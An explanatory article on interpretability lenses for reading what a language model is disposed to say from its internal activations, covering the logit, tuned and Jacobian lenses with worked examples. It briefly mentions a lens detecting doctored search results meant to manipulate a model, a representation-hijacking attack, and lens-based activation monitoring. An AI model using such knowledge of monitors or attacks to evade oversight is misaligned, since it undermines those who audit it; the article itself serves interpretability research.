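# Reading the words a language model is disposed to say from its internal activations

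## What does it mean to read words from a model's activations?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Along the way, it produces many intermediate results called activations, each a long list of numbers. For many activations, a fairly simple calculation can turn the numbers into a ranked list of words, and the top words often name something the model is computing at that moment. Researchers call this kind of method a lens. Much recent work concerns the Jacobian lens, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026.

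Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The model had to identify the animal before it could give the number of legs, but it wrote only the number. The lens showed "spider" partway through the computation. When the researchers swapped the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6", which is good evidence that the model was using the unwritten step.

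A model can reach a conclusion without writing it down, and its supervisor can ordinarily read only what it writes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the same research, gives cases where this matters more than in the spider example. When Claude read search results that someone had doctored to manipulate it, the lens list contained "injection" and "fake". When it read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the list contained "ERROR". Such readouts appeal to people who audit models.

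### From text to scores

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. "Spider" may be one token, while "photosynthesis" takes several. Each token occupies one token position. The model looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes it through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, has 34 layers.

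*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of what happens in the stack of layers. Every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes a result, and adds it back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. For lenses, an activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position. A twelve-token prompt in a 34-layer model has 408 activations, and a lens produces a separate word list for each.

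Most of the computation within a layer handles each position separately. The exception is attention, which takes information from the residual stream at one position and writes it into the stream at another. In models that generate text from left to right, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. What the model computes at the word "webs" can therefore affect its prediction of the next token and also its prediction fifty tokens later.

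After the last layer come three short steps. Final normalisation rescales the vector. In the common form that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out, it divides the vector $z$ by its root-mean-square size $r(z)$ and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The unembedding, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token, then turns the result into one score per token. These scores are the logits. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

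$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is now the logit of token $i$. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never changes the order, so a researcher who wants only a ranking can stop at the logits.

At the final layer, the model itself turns an activation into a ranking of words. A lens does the same for an activation from a middle layer, which is difficult because the remaining layers have not yet processed it.

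### Directions

A concept often corresponds, at least approximately, to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers in an activation. Adding more of the pattern to an activation strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens the concept. A single number seldom means anything on its own. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that a concept usually spreads over many numbers, and that one number can take part in several unrelated computations.

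The inner product measures how much of a direction an activation contains. To compute it, we multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. For example, suppose activations have only two numbers and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 1) gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The activation (−4, 3) is a larger vector, but it gives zero because it has no component along that direction. The unembedding uses the same calculation. Each of its rows is a direction for one token, and the token's logit is the inner product of that row with the normalised final vector.

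It is less obvious that activations in the middle of the model should relate to words. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers a reason in a commentary on the work of Gurnee and colleagues. Earlier studies of factual recall indicate that a model given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", along with "Chicago" and other facts, before the word "sport" appears. Many later computations might use the fact, so it is efficient to store it in one standard direction that they can all read. One of those computations is saying the word. A link between stored concepts and vocabulary is therefore plausible, though Nanda does not expect a perfect match, because some concepts have no single token and a concept that only one narrow mechanism uses may never be stored in the shared format.

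### Slopes and Jacobians

The Jacobian is the generalisation of a slope. For the function $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ the slope is 6, which means that raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.06 (the exact figure is 0.0601). A function with several inputs and several outputs needs a slope for every pair of input and output, and the Jacobian is the table of all these slopes. Take a function that turns two numbers into two:

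$$f(x, y) = (xy,\; x + y^2), \qquad J(x,y) = \begin{pmatrix} y & x \\ 1 & 2y \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J(2,3) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row holds the slopes of the first output, and the bottom row holds those of the second. Suppose $x$ rises by 0.01 from 2 and $y$ falls by 0.01 from 3. The Jacobian predicts that the first output changes by 3 × 0.01 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.01 and the second by 0.01 − 6 × 0.01 = −0.05. The true changes are 0.0099 and −0.0499.

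The slopes depend on the starting point. At $x = 0$, $y = 1$ the same function has the Jacobian

$$J(0,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and there a small change in $y$ has, to a first approximation, no effect on the first output at all.

In a language model, the input is an activation at some layer and position, and the output is the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one. If each vector has 4,000 entries, the Jacobian has 16 million. Multiplying it by the unembedding gives the effect of a small change to the activation, in any direction, on the score of every token. Nanda describes the Jacobian as an estimate of what a model would become more likely to say if a concept were very slightly more present. But the slopes vary here too, because they depend on the rest of the prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian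 Lens* that a Jacobian describes the model only near the point where it is computed.

### Verbalisable representations

A representation is verbalisable if the model is disposed to put it into words when the occasion arises, even if it isn't doing so now. Scientists who study human consciousness have long used a person's ability to report something as the main sign of conscious access to it. Gurnee and colleagues took the idea of verbalisability from this research, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

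An experiment with planted "thoughts" illustrates the definition. The protocol comes from Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters, subtracted its activations on a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's activations during a conversation. The instructions told the model to report any thought that seemed to come from outside. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength.

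Gurnee and colleagues used a variant in which the user's message ends by asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, "If so, what is the thought about?" At first they injected nothing and started the model's reply with a claim to have detected something. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". The lens had already ranked "elephant" near the top at the comma after "If so" in the user's message, before the reply began. This suggested to them that the model's answer drew on whatever was in verbalisable form while it processed the question.

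To test this, the researchers injected the lens direction for another word, "lightning", while the model processed the user's message. The model then reported lightning, but did not produce the word earlier in its reply. The injection had a strong effect only where the reply called for the name of the thought. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials.

The lens is built from effects on output, so some link between its directions and the model's reports is guaranteed, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The timing is more informative, because a direction that forced its word out at every opportunity would have produced it before the question was asked. Still, the result does not show that the model recognises its own states, since a model may be able to verbalise a concept without being able to introspect on it. Lindsey describes how a model pushed towards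 the word "love" might begin a reply with "I am thinking about" and then complete it with "love", without having registered anything about itself beforehand.

Models also use some information that is not verbalisable. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose suitable verbs, but "past" never appeared in the lens list. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while Claude was processing the same passage. Claude used the information both times, but only when it was asked explicitly was the information in a form that the lens could read.

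### Standing dispositions and prompt-specific content

If we slightly strengthen the direction for "France" while a model processes "The capital of France is", the score of "Paris" should rise. In a prompt about the language most people in France speak, the same change should favour "French". Both effects are prompt-specific content because they depend on how the prompt uses the concept. If the change also makes the word "France" itself more likely, now or later, across many kinds of prompts, that effect is a standing disposition.

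A Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes effects that recur across prompts with effects peculiar to a few. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average Jacobians over many prompts, which keeps the recurring effects and shrinks the rest. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache regard this averaging as the core of the method. In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), they argue that it separates content poised for report from content that affects the output only in one context.

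The two small Jacobians above show how this can work, and where it can go wrong. Their average is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower-left slope was 1 at both points, so its average is also 1. The upper-right slope was 2 at one point and 0 at the other, so its average of 1 is wrong at both. Ostrow and colleagues make the same objection about real models, arguing that there is no reason to expect an average Jacobian to behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. They give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process each feature differently. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the average isolates a real disposition, since the definition alone does not guarantee it.

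### Averaging the map and averaging the activations

The Jacobian lens averages maps to produce one fixed matrix per layer, which a researcher then applies to a single activation from a single prompt. Averaging removes prompt-specific effects from the matrix, but the activation still contains whatever the model has computed from the sentence about webs, so "spider" can appear in the list.

Researchers also average activations, for a different purpose. Gurnee and colleagues prompted a model with "Tell me about" followed by a concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the mean over 100 other concepts. This gave them a vector for the concept without using a Jacobian. Another method is to average over many prompts that share a concept, usually subtracting a baseline mean. The result is a vector, whereas the averaged map is a matrix. It shows what the prompts have in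 common inside the model, which may include syntax, topic or anything else that happened to accompany the concept. By itself it does not show what that common part disposes the model to say.

One analysis can involve both kinds of averaging. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the averaged map to read a direction instead of a single activation, and ranks tokens by how closely their lens directions match it. If a researcher has made such a direction by averaging activations, a puzzling word in the list may come from the prompts that supplied the activations or from the separate set that supplied the Jacobians. Repeating the analysis with one set changed and the other held fixed can help to tell which.

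## How did earlier lenses read the middle layers, and where did they fail?

Researchers had been reading words from the middle layers of language models for six years before the Jacobian lens appeared. The main earlier methods date from 2020 to 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest, although the oldest, the logit lens, is still used because it needs no preparation. The Jacobian lens combines ideas from several of them, and their failures explain much of its design.

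### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied a model's final normalisation and unembedding to activations from earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. For an activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and the unembedding $W_U$, the logit lens is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this omits. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so the model's real logits are

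$$W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

where $F_k(h_k)$ is what the layer that reads $h_k$ adds. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero.

This worked surprisingly well on the largest, 48-layer version of GPT-2. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech, then better guesses, which often settled near the final prediction long before the last layer. For text ending in "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor" (for "autoreceptor"), and later layers gave "oregressive" (for "autoregressive").

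The lens works well late in the model because it skips only a few layers. To explain its success at earlier layers, nostalgebraist points out that each layer adds to an existing vector, so a layer can easily learn to leave the vector unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which encourages a model to make changes gradually over many layers. Both tend to keep the meaning of a direction the same from one layer to the next.

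However, nothing forces the middle layers to use the same coordinates as the final layer. Suppose activations have two numbers, and the unembedding scores "cat" by the first and "dog" by the second. A middle-layer activation is (1, 3), and the remaining layers swap the two numbers by adding (2, −2). The final vector is (3, 1), so the model outputs "cat". The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to (1, 3) and gives "dog", because the middle layer stores the information for "cat" in the second number.

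Real models have versions of this problem. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. With two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. In such a layer, reading the activation at "webs" just returns "webs". The lens almost never did this with GPT-2, so the same formula extracts different kinds of information from different models.

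The logit lens also favours some words systematically. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how badly one probability distribution $q$ stands in for another, $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence between a lens's distribution and the model's is zero when the two agree. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and a lens gives each a third, the divergence is about 0.39 bits. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over many texts differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

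One cause is that the later layers' average contribution may be far from zero, which makes zero a poor substitute for it. Another is drift in how the activations vary from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues compared which entries of the activations tend to vary together at each layer, and found that these patterns grow less alike the further apart two layers are. The drift remained when they excluded a few entries whose extremely large variation distorts the comparison.

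The problem persisted in models released after 2022. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) used the logit lens to study an attack in which the context changes what a harmless word such as "carrot" stands for inside a model. The lens showed the change in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it produced mostly fragments such as "csi" and "ahl", and the researchers switched to another tool.

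Even in GPT-2, a word's absence from the lens's readout is hard to interpret. nostalgebraist gave the model a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. The readout alone doesn't show whether the model retrieved the word from the earlier position only at the end or had it sooner in a form the lens could not read.

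### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed a repair, the tuned lens. They added a learned vector $b_\ell$ to make up for what the remaining layers contribute on average, and a learned matrix $A_\ell$ to translate from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the final layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

An affine map multiplies its input by a matrix and then adds a constant, and each layer has its own map. In the cat-and-dog example, the right matrix swaps the two numbers and the constant is zero.

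The model itself stays frozen while training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the lens's distribution $q_\ell$ match the model's final distribution $p$ as closely as possible, on average over texts $x$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x) \,\|\, q_\ell(x)\big) \big]$$

Each map starts as the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. The trained lens predicted the model's output better than the logit lens did, with much less bias, and it worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

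But this objective rewards a lens for giving the answer early. Suppose a question has the answer "red", and the model must first identify the planet Mars to reach it. The model's final output gives "red" a probability of 0.9, "Mars" 0.01 and everything else 0.09. At a middle layer, one lens reports what the model has worked out so far, giving "Mars" 0.8, "red" 0.1 and everything else 0.1. Another lens has learned that activations of this sort tend to precede colour words, and gives "red" 0.5, "Mars" 0.01 and everything else 0.49. The first lens diverges from the final output by about 2.8 bits and the second by about 0.5 bits, so training will prefer the second, even though it doesn't show that the model has identified Mars.

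Gurnee and colleagues observed this on a prompt of the same kind. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers. They suggest that the tuned lens infers from early signals what type of token is coming and then reports the likeliest token of that type. On a line of poetry it reported whitespace. They also found that in early layers the learned matrix is nearly the identity, so that almost all of the improvement over the logit lens comes from the constant, which is the same for every prompt. The tuned lens can therefore become a better predictor at those layers without reading anything more from the activation. (Their measured comparisons of the lenses concern a separate question, namely how often each one recovers a known intermediate concept.)

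Belrose and colleagues checked that their lens relies on directions the model uses. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's readout, then removed the same directions from the activations of Pythia 410M. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 at layer 18. This is good evidence that the lens does not exploit patterns irrelevant to the model, but it does not settle whether the lens names intermediate steps. A lens that turns "Mars" into "red" would also pass the test, because the direction for Mars affects the model's answer.

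Belrose and colleagues set out to follow how a prediction develops from layer to layer, so it would be unfair to call this a failure by the tuned lens's own standard. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tuned lens is designed to show what a model is likely to predict, which may differ from what it is computing.

### Averaged Jacobians for one relation

The direct precursor of the Jacobian lens came from research on how models recall facts. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied how a model gets from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to an object, such as "trumpet", when the prompt expresses a relation, such as "plays the". They asked whether one affine map could replace all the computation in between for every musician.

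They took the activation $s$ at the last token of the subject's name and the final-layer vector $f(s)$ from which the model predicts the object. Near one example $s_i$, with Jacobian $J_i$, the usual straight-line approximation is

$$f(s) \approx f(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

They computed this for eight examples of the relation and averaged the results. For most relations they tried, about five examples worked nearly as well. The averaging relies on the model being close to linear for the relation, with deviations in both value and slope that cancel out across subjects.

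The slopes turned out to be too shallow for a step as large as the one from one musician to another, so the researchers multiplied them by a factor $\beta$, set at 2.25 for the model GPT-J. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, rearrange the result in a way that shows what each part contributes:

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i f(s_i)}_{\text{averaged activation}} + \;\beta\,\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i\,(s - s_i)}_{\text{effect of this subject}}$$

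This formula uses both kinds of averaging. The first term is a mean of final-layer activations and does not depend on the subject. The second uses the averaged map to calculate how this subject differs from the examples. Without the factor $\beta$, the first term dominates, and the method gives much the same instrument for every subject.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations. For 48 per cent of them, the Jacobian-based map reproduced GPT-J's top answer for most subjects. An affine map fitted by ordinary regression to the same eight examples did worse, which makes sense because each example gives a regression only one input-output pair, while each Jacobian contains the slopes for every direction in the activation.

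They also ran the map backwards to find the change in the activation for Miles Davis that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar". After the edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Such edits succeeded about 81 per cent of the time on average across relations, so the maps capture something the model uses.

The method could also read facts that the model did not state. If a prompt says twice that the capital of England is Oslo, GPT-J usually repeats the error. On 11,891 prompts with repeated falsehoods like this, the averaged map for the relevant relation, applied at the subject's name, put the true answer among its top three tokens 71 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the model's own output.

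Linear methods did poorly on some relations. None matched GPT-J's answers for more than 6 per cent of company chief executives, though the model could name dozens of them. Rohweder and colleagues found a similar spread in the newer OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5 per cent agreement for capital cities and 7.5 per cent for people's fathers. They argue that the difference lies largely in the subject's activation. They built a readout with no information about the relation, using the neutral prompt "{} is known for", and its success predicted how well the relation-specific map would do (a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations). On this account, a linear map can extract the facts that a name readily brings up. The number of possible answers also matters, as the map does better than predicted on the gender of a name, which has only two options.

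### Reading several tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much a single activation reveals about tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J predicts "New", and they tried to read "York" from the same activation. Their best method inserted the activation into a separate prompt optimised for this task. It predicted the token after next with just over 48 per cent accuracy, against 20 per cent for a baseline that used only pairs of adjacent tokens. They tested it only where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably raised the accuracy. Accuracy for the token after next peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. A lens that decodes only the next token may therefore miss information about later tokens in the middle layers.

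### What a general lens still needed

The logit lens did not correct for changes in coordinates between layers. The tuned lens added a correction, but it was trained to predict the model's output, whereas reading intermediate steps requires a map based on what an activation causes. Hernandez and colleagues used a map that corrected for coordinates and was based on causal effects, but a researcher had to choose the relation in advance, which seriously limits its use for discovering computations that the researcher doesn't already suspect.

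The cat-and-dog example suggests why a Jacobian could meet both needs. The Jacobian of the layers that swap the two numbers is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying (1, 3) by the Jacobian gives (3, 1), which the unembedding correctly decodes as "cat". The correction comes from the layers themselves, with no training on their output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case in which the identity matrix replaces the Jacobian. Real layers are not linear, so their Jacobian changes from prompt to prompt, and a general lens needs an average Jacobian that does not depend on any one relation.

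## How does the Jacobian lens turn an activation into a list of words?

Gurnee and colleagues apply the Jacobian lens by multiplying an activation by the averaged matrix for its layer, then passing the product through the model's own final normalisation and unembedding. The logit lens works the same way but without the first multiplication.

### The formula

Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the final-layer vector at position $t'$. The matrix for layer $\ell$ is

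$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is the Jacobian for one pair of positions in one prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts, source positions $t$ (where the change starts), and target positions $t'$ at or after $t$ (where its effect arrives). The average includes later positions because a model often computes something well before it outputs it.

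The readout for an activation $h_\ell$ is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here is an invented example. Activations have two numbers, and the vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows in the unembedding are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.6) for "eight". A middle-layer activation is (1, 0), and $J_\ell$ sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). The logit lens takes the inner product of each row with (1, 0), and the J-lens takes it with (0, 1):

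| | the | spider | eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| J-lens | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The logit lens ranks "the" first and the J-lens ranks "spider" first. (The table leaves out normalisation, which in this simple case would multiply all the scores in a row by the same number.)

We can read the lens's list as the words that adding a small amount of the activation $h_\ell$ would favour in an average context. The lens multiplies the whole activation by $J_\ell$, a slope that describes the effect of small changes, so $J_\ell h_\ell$ does not predict the final vector. Similarly, the slope of $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$ is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18, but the value of the function is 9. The list still describes a small addition because normalisation removes the overall size of the product, so the lens gives the same list for an activation and for a thousandth of it.

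Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, argues that using a tiny nudge is an advantage. A regression from middle-layer vectors to final-layer vectors captures what the final layer usually contains when "basketball" is present earlier on, including everything the later layers infer from it. A tiny nudge is too weak to set off those inferences, so the slope should reflect only what the activation already contains. This is an intuition about why the method works, and it needs experimental support.

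### Computing the matrix

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute slopes in a neural network. It starts from a single output number and works backwards through the layers to find how much each earlier number affects it. One backward pass therefore gives one row of a Jacobian. The pseudocode that Gurnee and colleagues published goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward on one prompt and store the activations at every layer and position.
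2. Pick one entry of the final-layer vector, add up its values over all token positions, and backpropagate from the sum to every layer.
3. At each layer, average the resulting slopes over token positions. This gives one row of that layer's matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other entries, which completes the matrices for this prompt.
5. Do the same for every other prompt, and average the matrices entry by entry.

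A backward pass goes through the later layers to reach the earlier ones, so a single set of passes supplies the matrices for all layers. Adding up the target positions in step 2 avoids a separate pass for each one. The code doesn't need to exclude targets that come before the source, because information moves only forwards through the text and so those slopes are zero.

The pseudocode sums the effects over target positions, although the formula averages them. The documentation of *jacobian-lens* (2026), the companion code from Anthropic, also describes a sum over targets followed by an average over sources. In an invented prompt of three tokens whose activations are single numbers, suppose a change at the first position affects the three final numbers with slopes of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. A change at the second has slopes of 0.8 and 0.3 at the second and third positions, and a change at the third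 has a slope of 0.7 at its own. The sums are 1.2, 1.1 and 0.7, and their average is 1.0. A plain average over the six pairs of positions gives 0.5. With $T$ tokens the ratio is $(T+1)/2$, so if all prompts have the same length and all pairs count equally, the two versions differ only in scale, and normalisation removes that difference.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation that runs on a Mac, compared the computed slopes with the effects of actual small changes and found that they agreed to within about 1 to 2 per cent. This suggests the slopes are easy to compute correctly. It is harder to establish whether their average describes a real disposition and how much the readout depends on details of the method.

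Gurnee and colleagues fitted the lens on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, from text similar to what models see in pretraining. Fitting is fairly slow because each prompt requires one backward pass for every number in an activation. *Anthropic's J-Lens* (2026), an engineering analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that one prompt took about 22 seconds on a single L4 graphics processor for GPT-2 medium, whose activations have 1,024 numbers. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take between six and seven hours.

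Large models need far more computation. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* (2026) documents a lens for a model with 65 source layers and activations of 6,144 numbers. Computing 64 rows at a time took 96 backward passes and almost nine minutes per prompt on a machine with eight H200 processors. Processing all 250 prompts, split between two such machines, took 18.6 hours. A lens only has to be computed once for each model, and the Hugging Face folder *jacobian lens* has ready-made lenses for a number of open models.

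### One direction per token

Multiplying the unembedding by $J_\ell$ gives another matrix with one row for each token, $W_U J_\ell$, but its rows are directions at layer $\ell$, which Gurnee and colleagues call J-lens vectors. The J-lens vector for "spider" is the average gradient of the "spider" score, so on average a small step along it raises the score more than an equally small step in any other direction.

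In the invented example, suppose that $J_\ell$ also sends (0, 1) to (1, 0.5). Then

$$W_U J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.6 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0.5), and its inner product with the activation (1, 0) is 1, the same score as before. A researcher can therefore either map the activation forward to the final layer and compare it with the unembedding, or map the unembedding back to layer $\ell$ and compare it with the activation.

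Final normalisation complicates this slightly. In the notation of *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, with $r$ for a vector's size as before, $\Gamma$ for the learned factors and $u_w$ for the unembedding row of token $w$ written as a column, the token's score is

$$\frac{u_w^\top\, \Gamma J_\ell h_\ell}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)} = \frac{d_\ell(w)^\top h_\ell}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)}, \qquad d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top\, \Gamma u_w$$

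The denominator is positive and the same for every token, so a token's rank depends only on the inner product of $d_\ell(w)$ with the activation. The rows of $W_U J_\ell$ omit $\Gamma$. They give the same ranking if the learned factors are all equal, and approximate it otherwise.

### Ranking every token

The most common way to use the lens is to sort the whole vocabulary by score and look at the top of the list. Gurnee and colleagues display the results for a prompt as a grid of token positions and layers, with the top-ranked token in each cell. A user can also pin a token to follow its rank across the grid.

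One of their examples is the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "One. Two. Three. Four. Five.", as The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* (2026) reports, and nothing about introspection. The lens gave the following:

| Part of the model | Readout |
|---|---|
| Roughly the first third of the layers | Mostly noise |
| Middle layers, on the task | "counting", with "halfway" and "done" as the count advances |
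| Middle layers, on introspection | "thoughts", "AI", "claude", "consciousness" |
| Last few layers | The next token of the output |

"Halfway" and "done" appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. They suggest that the model keeps track of its progress, and the other words suggest that it follows the instruction to introspect while it writes something else. However, the researchers chose which tokens to pin. With tens of thousands of tokens and many cells to search, it is easy to find a few that seem to support an interpretation, so I would not treat an example like this as strong evidence without interventions or a systematic count.

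*J-Space* compares the two lenses layer by layer on Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers shown, the logit lens gave possible continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". It gave "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens gave "spiders" by layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. For this prompt, the J-lens showed the animal about five layers earlier. Its top words were poor continuations of the sentence, but they were sensible intermediate steps towards a good one.

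### Scoring one token

A researcher can check whether an activation contains "fraud" without scoring any other token, by taking the inner product of the activation with the J-lens vector for "fraud" and setting a threshold above which the concept counts as present. Gurnee and colleagues also use cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, so that an activation does not score highly just because it is large.

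Scoring only chosen tokens also greatly reduces the computation needed for monitoring. Most of the computation in a full readout comes from the unembedding, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than the activation has dimensions. *Anthropic's J-Lens* calculates that, for GPT-2 medium, a full readout at one layer adds about 17 per cent to the computation needed for each token. A full readout at all 24 layers would take about four times as much computation as running the model. Scoring 1,000 chosen tokens at five layers adds less than 2 per cent, since the J-lens vectors can be computed in advance.

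A monitor that checks only a short list of words should use the scores before softmax. Softmax makes probabilities add up to one, so applying it to a list of violent words alone gives at least one of them a substantial probability, even when the user has asked about the weather in London.

### Decomposing an activation

A ranked list often contains near-duplicates. In another invented example, suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0) for "spider", (0.8, −0.6) for "spiders" and (0, 1) for "eight", and the activation is (3, 1). The scores are 3, 1.8 and 1, so the top two tokens are "spider" and "spiders", which is hardly more informative than "spider" alone. "Eight" ranks below "spiders" even though the activation is exactly three times the vector for "spider" plus the vector for "eight".

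To find descriptions of this kind, Gurnee and colleagues look for a few J-lens vectors whose weighted sum comes as close as possible to the activation:

$$h_\ell \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\, v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

An algorithm called gradient pursuit picks the vector that best matches the part of the activation still unexplained, adjusts the weights of all the vectors chosen so far, and repeats until it has $k$ vectors. In the example, it picks "spider" first, which leaves (0, 1) unexplained. "Spiders" now scores −0.6, and the algorithm picks "eight" next. The weights cannot be negative, so the result never describes an activation as one concept minus another.

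Decomposition also works on a direction instead of an activation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* uses both decomposition and token ranking, and reports the lowest-scoring tokens as well as the highest. The lowest-scoring tokens matter for a direction because it can separate two opposite tendencies.

### The J-space

For a chosen $k$, the J-space at a layer is the set of all points that decompose into a sum of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with non-negative weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually set $k$ no higher than 25, because they found that about 25 J-lens vectors are meaningfully active at a time. They acknowledge that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

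A model has more tokens than an activation has entries, and the J-lens vectors typically span the entire space. If the definition allowed unlimited vectors and weights of either sign, the J-space would therefore include every possible activation. Because the number of vectors is limited, only some activations lie in the J-space or near it. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, and its non-J-space component is the remainder. How much of an activation lies in each component has to be measured.

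The J-space is made up of cones that start at zero, one for each choice of $k$ J-lens vectors. With $k = 1$ and three J-lens vectors, these cones are three half-lines. Adding a point on one half-line to a point on another usually gives a point on none of them. The J-space is therefore not a vector space, despite its name, because a vector space contains the sum of any two of its members.

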